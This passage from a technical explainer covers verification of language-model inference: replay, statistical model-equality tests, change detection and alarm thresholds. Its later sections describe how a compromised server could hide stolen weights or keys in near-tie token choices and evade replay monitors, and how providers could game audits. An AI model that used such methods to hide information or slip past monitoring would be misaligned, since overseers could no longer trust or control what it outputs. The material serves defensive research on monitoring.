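A cryptographic proof gives a stronger guarantee and lets a monitor check a computation without repeating it, but generating the proof takes much longer than running the model. In early 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that an existing system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. By 2026, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. These proofs cover every generated token and the use of the seed, but they apply to a version of the model that calculates only with integers. That version's most likely token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a provider would have to serve the integer version. Other systems cover less. According to Solberg, Anthropic's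 FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but by default it checks only one token per proof and does not check sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* describes proving 5 of the 163 parts of a Llama-2-70B computation in 1,259 seconds. If one of the parts subject to random checking were faulty, the chance of selecting it would be 3 in 161, or about 2%. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, caution that the reported figures are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and length of input.

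### What a replay requires

The monitor needs the model's weights. Anyone can replay a model whose weights are public, but only the developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, can replay a closed one, so customers of a closed commercial service cannot use Token-DiFR or either of the fingerprint methods on their own.

The monitor also needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure. If the provider could choose the seed freely, it could try many and deliver whichever reply it preferred, so Solberg's system derives the seed from a number that the client supplies. The procedure matters because some software does not use the Gumbel-Max trick, and may instead place the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw one random number, and pick the token whose interval contains it. If "paid" occupies 0 to 0.60 and "sent" 0.60 to 0.90, a draw of 0.599 gives "paid", but a small change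 in the probabilities can make the same draw give "sent". The monitor therefore has to score how close the draw was to the delivered token's interval.

Speculative decoding further complicates replay. It saves time by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to replay one version of this method but have not tested it. Their approach would require the server to record how each token was chosen.

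The monitor needs no seed at temperature 0, so the researchers used that setting to audit five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit reference and those of a version with an 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit model it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit model, and its scores were close to those of one. The scores for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more.

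Much of the deviation probably arose because Cerebras and DeepInfra inserted the customer's text into an older template with a different system prompt, so the higher scores did not necessarily mean that the companies used worse models. A replay must use the exact prompt that the model received, including everything the provider adds. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of audit by running the approved model only for requests at temperature 0.

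For the invoice assistant, the exact prompt includes every email and database result that the model read. The monitor has to use recorded copies, since the balance or the supplier list may have changed before the replay. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) notes that a replay tests whether the output is consistent with the record but cannot show that the recorded event took place. If someone forged the database result before the server recorded it, the replay would use the forged result.

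Finally, a replay needs a GPU system that can run the full model. The operator can limit the cost by checking a random sample of replies, because a wrong setting or a coarser copy of the model usually affects every reply. If the provider cannot predict which replies the monitor will check, it cannot cheat only on the others. The sample may still miss occasional substitutions.

### Agreement with the reference is not approval of the output

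Replay detects only departures from the reference, so it misses any bug or bad decision that the deployed system and the reference share. If the approved model made the payment in run C after reading the email, the reference would do the same after reading the recorded copy. The scores would be at or near zero, and the monitor would accept a payment that the supplier-list rule rejects.

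## Comparing many runs statistically

Some requirements concern how runs relate to one another, so a monitor cannot check them on a single output. Suppose a company has to treat its suppliers equally. Its invoice assistant pays one supplier on day 3 and another supplier's almost identical invoice on day 28. Both payments meet the company's 30-day deadline, and an assistant that always paid on day 3, or always on day 28, would treat suppliers equally. This assistant breaks the requirement by paying the two invoices at such different times.

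Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for such requirements in 2008. An ordinary property, such as never paying an invoice twice, classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable. A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs this way, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is acceptable.

If a system is supposed to be reproducible, two runs that give different outputs for the same input and seed are enough to prove that it is not. The claim that a provider still serves the same model is harder to refute because it concerns probabilities. Suppose the approved model writes "paid" 73% of the time and "sent" 27% of the time, and a substitute splits them 60 to 40. Either model could produce any sequence of the two words. If "paid" appears only 60 times in 100 runs, the approved model is an unlikely but possible source, because it would write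 "paid" 60 or fewer times in less than 1% of such sets of runs. A monitor that rejects the claim on such evidence must therefore accept some rate of false alarms.

### Similar inputs with different outputs

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, describe a monitor for equal treatment. It stores every input x and output z, and raises an alarm when a new input resembles an earlier one but the outputs differ. Given a distance d_X between inputs, a distance d_Z between outputs, and limits ε and δ, every pair of decisions must satisfy

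if d_X(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, then d_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ.

With each alarm, the monitor lists the earlier decisions that conflict with the new one, so that a person can compare them.

The verdict depends on the choice of distances. Suppose a monitor describes each invoice by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the amount and one for how long the company has known the supplier. Two invoices with the values (0.42, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.31) are 0.03 apart if the distance is the largest difference in any feature. If a fraud model pays one and holds the other, a monitor with ε = 0.05 raises an alarm and one with ε = 0.02 does not. Both monitors ignore the bank account, so they would also raise an alarm if the model paid a genuine invoice and rightly held a forged copy that differed only in its account number.

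For images, Gupta and colleagues either compared the pixels directly or used a separate AI model to convert each image into a list of numbers that reflects its content. With the second method, two photographs of the same object can count as similar even if most of their pixels differ.

Any model that turns scores into decisions will treat some similar inputs near its cut-off differently, so the monitor checks only the inputs that actually occur. An alarm proves that the model does not treat all similar inputs alike, but the absence of an alarm shows only that it has treated them alike so far. The definition also assumes the model always gives the same output for the same input. With a nondeterministic system, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever benign variation produced two sufficiently different decisions on the same invoice.

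Searching the earlier decisions takes the most computation. The simplest method compares the new input with every earlier one. After a million decisions with 24 features each, this takes 24 million comparisons of single numbers. An index makes the search faster, but rebuilding it after every decision would take too long. One version of the monitor therefore searches recent decisions directly and rebuilds the index for older ones only at intervals. Another divides the inputs into cells of width ε and searches only the new input's cell and its neighbours.

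Gupta and colleagues tested the monitors on a sequence of 10.5 million decisions and on images with about 150,000 features. They report processing times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for large image models. In their tests on images and on decisions about people, the simplest search was the fastest because the histories were short.

The monitors found violations in nearly all of these tests, including some in image models trained to resist small changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, such a model's violation rate was about a fifth of an ordinary model's, but on the similar set CIFAR-100 it was about nine-tenths. The researchers had deliberately altered some of the images, so the rates do not show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

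### Comparing two samples of text

A monitor can check whether a provider serves the expected model by comparing the provider's outputs with a reference sample. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that does this, using the same prompts and sampling settings for both samples. The reference sample can come from published weights or from the same provider at an earlier date. The test needs only the text of the outputs, not logits or a seed.

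Their best-performing test counts the positions at which two completions have the same token and uses that count as their similarity. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, for the reference sample P and the provider's sample Q:

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

Suppose the reference sample contains "paid in full today" and "paid in full now", and the sample from the provider's model contains "paid in part today" and "paid in part now". Counting each word as a token, the two completions within each sample agree at three positions, and completions from different samples agree at 2.5 positions on average. The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.5 = 1.

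With so few completions, that value could easily be due to chance. The monitor can check this by shuffling the completions between the two samples many times and recalculating the MMD each time. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, it flags the distributions as different. The false alarm rate is then about 5% per test.

A test's power is the share of real differences it detects. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens in each. The median power was 77.4% across a range of changes that included watermarks (statistical patterns a provider adds to mark its text) and coarser copies of the model. The test was much weaker at distinguishing the FP16 and FP32 versions of the same model. In a separate experiment that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a switch to a different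 model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs.

When the researchers audited nine companies in summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services they tested differed from the weights Meta had published. These results are too old to describe the services today, but they show how far a service can deviate without the provider disclosing it. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

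The test also works for closed models if the reference sample comes from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on three shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer commercial models. On two sets of questions, one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 outputs differed from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the samples it compared.

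### Ranking one reply among a hundred

A dishonest provider might recognise a test that sends the same prompt many times and answer it with the approved model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt to the provider only once and use prompts from real conversations.

For each of 100 prompts, the monitor gets one reply from the provider and generates 100 replies with the reference. It then scores every reply. At each position, the reference ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply in which every token ranks first scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

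The monitor next ranks the provider's reply by score among the 100 reference replies. If 37 of them have a lower score and there are no ties, the provider's reply gets the value 0.37. If both models are the same, every value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the values for 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If the provider's model often chooses tokens that the reference considers unlikely, the values cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the values depart from an even spread.

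This method needs the reference's logits, so it works only for models whose weights the monitor can access. It also requires 10,000 reference replies per test, although Zhu and colleagues limited them to 30 tokens each.

They compared the test with model equality testing in simulations where the provider sent a share of its requests to a coarser copy of the model. The table shows each test's power, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

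| Model | Copy | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit copies. Zhu and colleagues ran model equality testing on ten prompts with ten replies each, less text than Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, so the comparison does not show the best that either test can do.

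Zhu and colleagues also tested live services against a reference on an A6000 GPU. When they ran the same models on an A100, the rank-based test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and model equality testing in 8% to 14%. Changing the type of GPU therefore caused few extra alarms.

A formatting difference had a much larger effect. For one service running Mistral-7B, model equality testing raised an alarm in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in 19% of trials. The service had removed the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rate for model equality testing to 21%.

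### Average cross-entropy and its weakness

Average cross-entropy detected the wrong temperature when Token-DiFR could not. To calculate it, the monitor takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference gives each delivered token, and averages the results. This requires the model's weights, but no seed or additional replies.

If the reference gives "paid" a probability of 73% and "sent" 27%, their cross-entropies are 0.31 and 1.31. Over many such steps, correct sampling gives an average of about 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31 = 0.58. A model that chooses "sent" too often has a higher average.

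Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this check needs five to ten times as many tokens as seeded replay to detect faults such as a coarser copy. The expected average cross-entropy also depends on the task. It is low for counting upwards, which is predictable, and high for a list of random numbers, even if the model samples both correctly. The monitor therefore has to compare texts of the same kind.

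A changed model can also match the expected average. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with two altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with 4-bit weights and the other with an 8-bit cache. They adjusted the temperature of each until its average cross-entropy matched the reference's. Detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance, while seeded replay still detected both versions.

Different distributions can share the same value of a statistic, so matching one statistic does not show that two distributions are equal. Suppose the approved model writes "paid" 50% of the time, and "sent" and "settled" 25% each. In base 2, the three words have cross-entropies of 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.5 at those frequencies. A substitute that writes "paid" and "sent" equally often and never writes "settled" also averages 1.5.

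The MMD used in model equality testing has a similar gap because it compares completions position by position. Suppose the reference model outputs "paid today" half the time and "sent tomorrow" the other half, while the provider's model outputs "paid tomorrow" and "sent today" half the time each. The two models never produce the same completion, but each word appears at each position equally often in both. The true MMD is therefore zero, so a larger sample would not reveal the difference.

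Gao and colleagues describe alternatives that can detect any difference if the samples are large enough. One counts two completions as similar only if they are identical, but long completions rarely repeat, so a sample of practical size may contain no matching pairs. Using several statistics makes it harder for a changed model to pass, but a pass still means only that the monitor found no difference.

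### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

More recent methods aim to detect changes cheaply enough to test often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of the leading candidates' probabilities, which some services return with the text. It does this ten times at the start and ten times later, then compares each candidate's average. Averaging smooths out rounding differences between requests. The monitor needs no reference model because it compares the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

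The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes as slight as one extra training step. It achieved an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing with ten completions for each of 25 prompts. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $146 with model equality testing. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities this method needs.

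They also monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months. On 14 services run by one provider, Fireworks, the method found nine likely changes over a combined 4.1 years of observation. New hardware or software can also alter the probabilities, so these findings do not show that the provider replaced a model. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for services that return only text, using prompts for which the two leading tokens are nearly tied. The monitor sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Even a slight change in the model can make the same one of the two tokens appear every time. Suppose a service has answered a prompt with "paid" and "sent" equally often. If nothing has changed and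 the requests are independent, the probability of ten identical answers in a row is only about 0.2%.

For most of the commercial services they tested, the researchers found enough such prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods and is about as accurate as methods that use token probabilities. Like the previous method, it cannot identify the cause of a change.

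The choice of prompt matters in other tests too. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test detected a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model in 42% of queries when the prompt had many plausible answers, but in 6% when it had few, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5%. New tests include *Ventor-QTest* (August 2026) and *API-TAIL* (October 2026).

### Two cases from commercial services

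In 2025, Moonshot AI compared vendors that served its model Kimi K2. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics about the model's tool calls. Comparing tool calls is more relevant than comparing wording for a company whose assistant makes payments through tool calls. According to *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a program called Kimi Vendor Verifier now checks other companies' versions of the Kimi models.

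Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults in its service, including the sampling bug that put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the postmortem reported that the faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

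A partial fault can be hard to detect with the MMD. If a random share s of the replies comes from a faulty distribution and the rest are normal, the MMD is s² times what it would be if every reply were faulty. For s = 0.16, the MMD is about 1/39 as large. An operator that knows which server produced each reply can avoid much of this dilution by testing each server separately.

Benchmark scores can miss such faults too, because they record only whether an answer is correct. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD of two versions of a model and the difference in their scores on a programming test. In some cases, both versions did badly but made completely different mistakes.

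All these sample comparisons work best when a change lasts long enough to affect many outputs. If one reply in a sample of 250 is faulty, s is 0.004 and the MMD is 0.000016 times its full value. A provider could therefore pass the test in the same week its model sent the €4,200 to the account ending in 31 for one invoice and to the account ending in 86 for the next. If the provider failed, the company would have reason to investigate the service, but it would still have to check each payment against the supplier list to find the wrong ones.

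## Setting the alarm threshold and adding up evidence

A false alarm rate that looks small can still produce too many alarms to investigate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 token in 10,000 and these errors are independent, the chance that a 500-token response contains at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. A service that writes 10,000 such responses a day would have to investigate nearly 500 of them, even if nothing was wrong.

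Raising the alarm threshold reduces this number but lets more faults through. Suppose a monitor averages replay scores over batches of 1,000 tokens. Honest batches score 0.010 on average and faulty ones 0.016, both with a standard deviation of 0.002. The table shows the error rates if batch scores are normally distributed.

| Tokens per batch | Alarm threshold | False alarm rate per batch | Miss rate per batch |
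|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 0.013 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

If the token scores are independent, using four times as much text halves the standard deviation of their mean, so the rates of false alarms and missed faults both fall. But the monitor then takes longer to produce a result, and the operator has to choose the batch size without knowing how large a fault will be.

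### Rare faults and repeated tests

When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of a million responses are faulty, and the monitor catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the acceptable ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. If a bug affected a tenth of all responses, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

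A second check on the flagged responses helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Running the same replay again would not help much, because a near-tie that caused the first false alarm would probably cause another.

Repeated testing also increases the number of false alarms. A monitor that tests a service every week, with a false alarm rate of 5% per test, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The operator could limit the yearly chance to 1% by dividing that 1% among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.02% for each, but every test would then miss more faults. The operator would also have to decide in advance how long the monitoring will last. If the monitor evaluates each week separately, it may never detect a deviation that is too small to stand out in one week,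 even if the deviation continues for years.

### How much a compromised server could send unnoticed

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can try to stay below it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who controls the server running a language model and tries to send out the model's weights in ordinary responses. In the paper's design, a separate system logs every prompt, response and seed, and an isolated monitor replays a random sample.

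The monitor recreates the random draws as Token-DiFR does, then estimates the probability that benign noise would make the delivered token win. The assumed size of that noise therefore acts as a tolerance. In the earlier replay example, the total for "settled" was 1.80 below the total for "paid". If noise shifts each total with a standard deviation of 1, "settled" beats "paid" about 10% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it practically never does.

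A token counts as safe if this likelihood is above a threshold. This test was unreliable on its own because about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which uses the token's rank among the reference's logits before the random draws. A token below the likelihood threshold counts as suspicious if it ranks near the top, for example roughly in the top eight, and as dangerous if it ranks lower.

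The tolerance also limits how much information an attacker can send without detection. If the monitor would accept only one token at a position, the attacker can convey nothing there. A choice among n acceptable tokens can convey at most log₂ n bits, so eight candidates allow at most 3 bits, compared with about 16 for a free choice from the whole vocabulary. The sum of these limits over all positions is the most an attacker can send undetected by any method.

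Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions allow more than one token. If each of these allowed two, the ceiling would average 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1% of the 16 bits. Their measured ceiling for Qwen3-30B-A3B is higher but still below 0.5%, so sending data would take more than 200 times as long as with a free choice of tokens. If a service sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, the time needed to send out a one-terabyte model would rise from about one day to more than 200.

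The paper's abstract puts the false alarm rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1% of tokens, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The paper has no table of results to check against, but its plots show the rate in percent, so 0.01% is more likely. If the errors were independent, about 5% of 500-token responses would contain a false alarm at a rate of 0.01%, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

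These false alarm rates cover only dangerous tokens. For the main result, the researchers also allowed the monitor to label up to 0.5% of tokens suspicious. At that limit, again assuming independence, about 92% of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one suspicious token, so an operator could not investigate every such response.

The ceiling holds only if the logs are complete and the attacker cannot influence the random draws or send information in other ways, such as through response timing. The attacker must also be unable to predict which responses the monitor will replay. If 1% of responses contain deviations, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

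*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes using a similar ceiling to check compliance with agreements about what a data centre may compute. All network traffic would pass through a device that records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted data. The inspecting party would pick an output at random, and the operator would have to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of undeclared work. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

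A ceiling does not determine when the monitor should raise an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave that decision to the operator, because an attacker could concentrate deviations in one user's responses, spread them over many users, or use all of one GPU's output.

### Adding up evidence after every response

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that combines weak evidence from many responses. The operator can check the monitor after every response indefinitely, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1% as long as its calibration remains valid.

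The monitor replays each response and finds every mismatch, where the delivered token differs from the reference's choice. It then calculates the margin at each mismatch, which is the gap between the reference's two largest totals. Benign rounding mostly changes the choice when these totals are nearly equal, so a mismatch at a wide margin is stronger evidence of a deviation.

The monitor uses seven margin thresholds, which range from 0 to 2.29 for Llama-3.2-3B. For each threshold, it records whether the response contains a mismatch with a margin at or above it, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues call a margin event. In this model, a mismatch with a margin of 0.5 triggers the events for the five lowest thresholds. Each response counts only once per threshold, so the method does not require tokens to be independent.

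The monitor also needs an estimate of how often honest responses trigger each event. The researchers used 125 honest responses to choose the margin thresholds and another 125 to count events. Because a low count could be luck, they calculated an upper bound on the true rate. The bound is the rate at which a count that low would have a probability of about 0.07%. An event that never occurred in 125 responses gets a bound of 5.6%. With 1,250 responses and no events, the bound would be 0.6%.

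For each threshold, the evidence starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and q is the upper bound on the benign rate. The number λ works like the size of a bet that the event will occur, and the monitor must choose it before it processes the response.

Suppose q is 0.05. The largest bet the method allows is 0.5/q = 10. With this bet, an event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5, and a response without the event multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If honest responses trigger the event exactly 5% of the time, the average factor is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so they do not increase the evidence on average.

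The size of the bet depends on how often the event has occurred so far. In this example, the monitor bets the maximum only if its estimate of the event's rate is at least 52.5%, and it bets nothing if the estimate is at or below 5%. If the event never occurs, the evidence falls to about 0.29 over the first nine responses and then stays there. Further honest responses can still delay an alarm, because the estimate averages over all earlier responses. After 1,000 responses without the event, an attacker could trigger it in more than 50 responses in a row before the monitor started betting again.

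The monitor averages the evidence for the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This number is based on Ville's inequality, which can be explained with a gambling example. Suppose a gambler starts with €1, plays only fair or unfavourable games, and stops if she reaches €200. On average she ends with at most €1, so her chance of ever reaching €200 is at most 1 in 200, however long she plays. Similarly, honest responses have at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising the average to 200. Allowing another 0.5% for the risk that at least one of the seven upper bounds was too low brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

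Evidence of 1,400 for a single threshold is enough for an alarm, because 1,400/7 = 200. The table shows roughly how long it takes to reach 1,400 when q is 0.05 and the monitor bets the best amount for the actual event rate. Reaching it takes somewhat longer in practice, because the monitor has to estimate that rate first.

| Actual event rate | Factor if the event occurs | Factor if it does not | Responses needed |
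|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.4 | 0.98 | about 1,900 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.95 | about 350 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.84 | about 52 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | about 9 |

If an operator ran a separate monitor with a false alarm rate of at most 1% on each of 10,000 servers, and only one server was compromised, there could be up to about 100 false alarms for one correct alarm. An alarm therefore does not mean that the server is 99% likely to be compromised.

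### How often honest responses differ from the replay

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 250 test prompts from real conversations, with up to 512 tokens per response. The table shows how often honest responses differed from the replay.

| Model | Tokens with a mismatch | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
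|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

Responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B had about 280 tokens on average. If mismatches were independent and every response had this length, about 99% of responses would contain at least one. The actual share was 74.8%, so the mismatches were concentrated in some of the responses. An operator therefore gets a more reliable false alarm rate per response by measuring it directly than by calculating it from the rate per token.

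These rates also show why the monitor needs to record the margins. If it recorded only whether a response contained any mismatch, and the upper bound on the benign rate was 90%, each response with a mismatch would multiply the evidence by only 1.06, even with the largest bet. The evidence would take about 134 responses to reach 1,400, even if every one contained a mismatch. Mismatches are much rarer at wide margins. Less than 0.1% of tokens differed from the replay at the widest margins, compared with roughly 10% to 40% at the narrowest, depending on the model.

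### What the monitor detected

The researchers simulated two kinds of compromised server. The first did not have the seed, so it could not predict the reference's token, and its deviations occurred at wide margins as well as narrow ones. The monitor detected this server in every test, after a median of 6 responses for Llama-3.2-3B, 9 for Qwen3-32B, 10 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 14 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The other server knew the seed and deviated only at near-ties, so its changes resembled benign rounding. The researchers tested three settings per model, with a different amount of information sent at each. The table gives the amount in bits per token, followed by the share of tests in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses.

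| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 bits: 0% | 0.0182 bits: 45.9% | 0.0357 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 bits: 5.6% | 0.0258 bits: 100% | 0.0474 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 bits: 0% | 0.0165 bits: 0% | 0.0304 bits: 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 bits: 0% | 0.0238 bits: 0% | 0.0464 bits: 1.7% |

In six of the twelve settings, the monitor never raised an alarm. It did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest responses had more mismatches at wide margins. These mismatches raised the upper bounds and left little excess for the monitor to detect. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design was responsible, because the models also differ in family and software.

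The danger of undetected deviations depends on what an attacker wants to send. At 0.0304 bits per token, sending the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 30 billion 16-bit numbers) would take about 16 trillion tokens. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that their method can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot prevent the loss of small secrets.

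In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) objects to approximate matching because it leaves an attacker this kind of freedom. A monitor with a record of the batch and the other circumstances that affect rounding could repeat the computation exactly and would need no tolerance. The record has to be complete because, as Cankaya notes, unreported requests in a batch are one way to hide a computation.

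The monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest sequences of 250 responses for each model. The researchers created all the sequences for a model by resampling the same 250 responses, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent sequences would provide. In the original order, the evidence from honest responses never rose above about 1.2, far below the alarm threshold of 200. All the tests used the same small open models, so they don't show how the monitor would perform on the larger models that commercial services run.

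### Why an alarm on a single token failed

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a monitor that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, a rule they chose because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified one. The monitor raised an alarm in 98.4% to 100% of the honest sequences, depending on the model, but in none of the sequences from the server that did not know the seed.

The rule failed because the compromised server delivered only tokens with high logits, so the monitor labelled its deviations suspicious at worst. Honest deviations, however, could count as dangerous, because an honest server sometimes draws a low-ranked token and rounding can make the reference choose a different one. When the compromised server did know the seed, the rule raised an alarm in 63.1% to 100% of sequences, but it also raised one in nearly all honest sequences, so the alarms did almost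 nothing to distinguish the two servers.

### When calibration stops holding

The 1% limit on false alarms is guaranteed only while honest responses trigger each event no more often than its upper bound allows. Suppose the bound for an event is 5% and a software update raises its rate among honest responses to 7%. Evidence then builds up as it would for a real fault, and the monitor eventually raises a false alarm. If an update instead makes honest mismatches rarer, the old bounds become looser than necessary and the monitor misses more deviations, with no alarm to show that the bounds are out of date.

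New GPUs and kernels can change the size of rounding differences, and new prompts can change how often near-ties occur. Near-ties are common in high-entropy text such as stories, where many next tokens are plausible, and rarer in predictable text such as standard contract clauses. Suppose a monitor's false alarm rate is 0.02% per token for predictable text and 0.42% for stories. If the calibration set is 80% predictable text and 20% stories, the average rate is 0.1%. If customers later ask only for stories, the rate will be more than four times as high, even with the same model, software and hardware.

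*A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, a companion paper by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues due in December 2026, addresses this problem. Conformal methods set a threshold by comparing a new score with calibration scores. If a monitor has 999 honest scores and raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds all of them, the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,000, provided the new case is like the old ones. The paper's method equalises the false alarm rate per token across levels of entropy. It also tests whole responses, but it controls the error for a single test, not for unlimited monitoring.

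Longer prompts may also require new calibration. Rinberg and colleagues found that their detector became slightly less effective as prompts grew from 4,000 to 8,000 to 12,000 tokens.

Tests on a quiet server can underestimate the variation in a busy service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues processed one request at a time, so their mismatch rates don't include the effect of changing batch sizes. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with a fixed seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the responses as a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own server, only 0.2% did. The models differ, so server load may explain only part of the gap.

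Customers can also invalidate the calibration on purpose. The bounds apply to the average over all prompts, so someone who repeatedly sends prompts that produce many near-ties can raise the event rate without any fault in the server. If an attacker already controls the server during calibration, the attacker's deviations become part of the benign rate, and the monitor can detect only later changes.

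### A procedure for setting the threshold

The work of Karvonen, Rinberg, Ortega-Fernandez and their colleagues suggests a practical order of steps:

1. The operator defines acceptable variation by listing the permitted GPU types, software versions, number formats and sampling settings. Each addition to the list prevents some false alarms but can hide small faults, as the pooled tests of Token-DiFR showed.

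2. The operator calibrates on separate data, with one set of honest responses for choosing the score and its settings, another for setting the threshold, and a third for measuring the false alarm rate. Whole conversations should stay together. Karvonen and colleagues divided their data by token, which can put parts of the same response in both halves, while Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues divided theirs by prompt. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% per response, the operator needs about 3,000 independent honest responses without a single false alarm.

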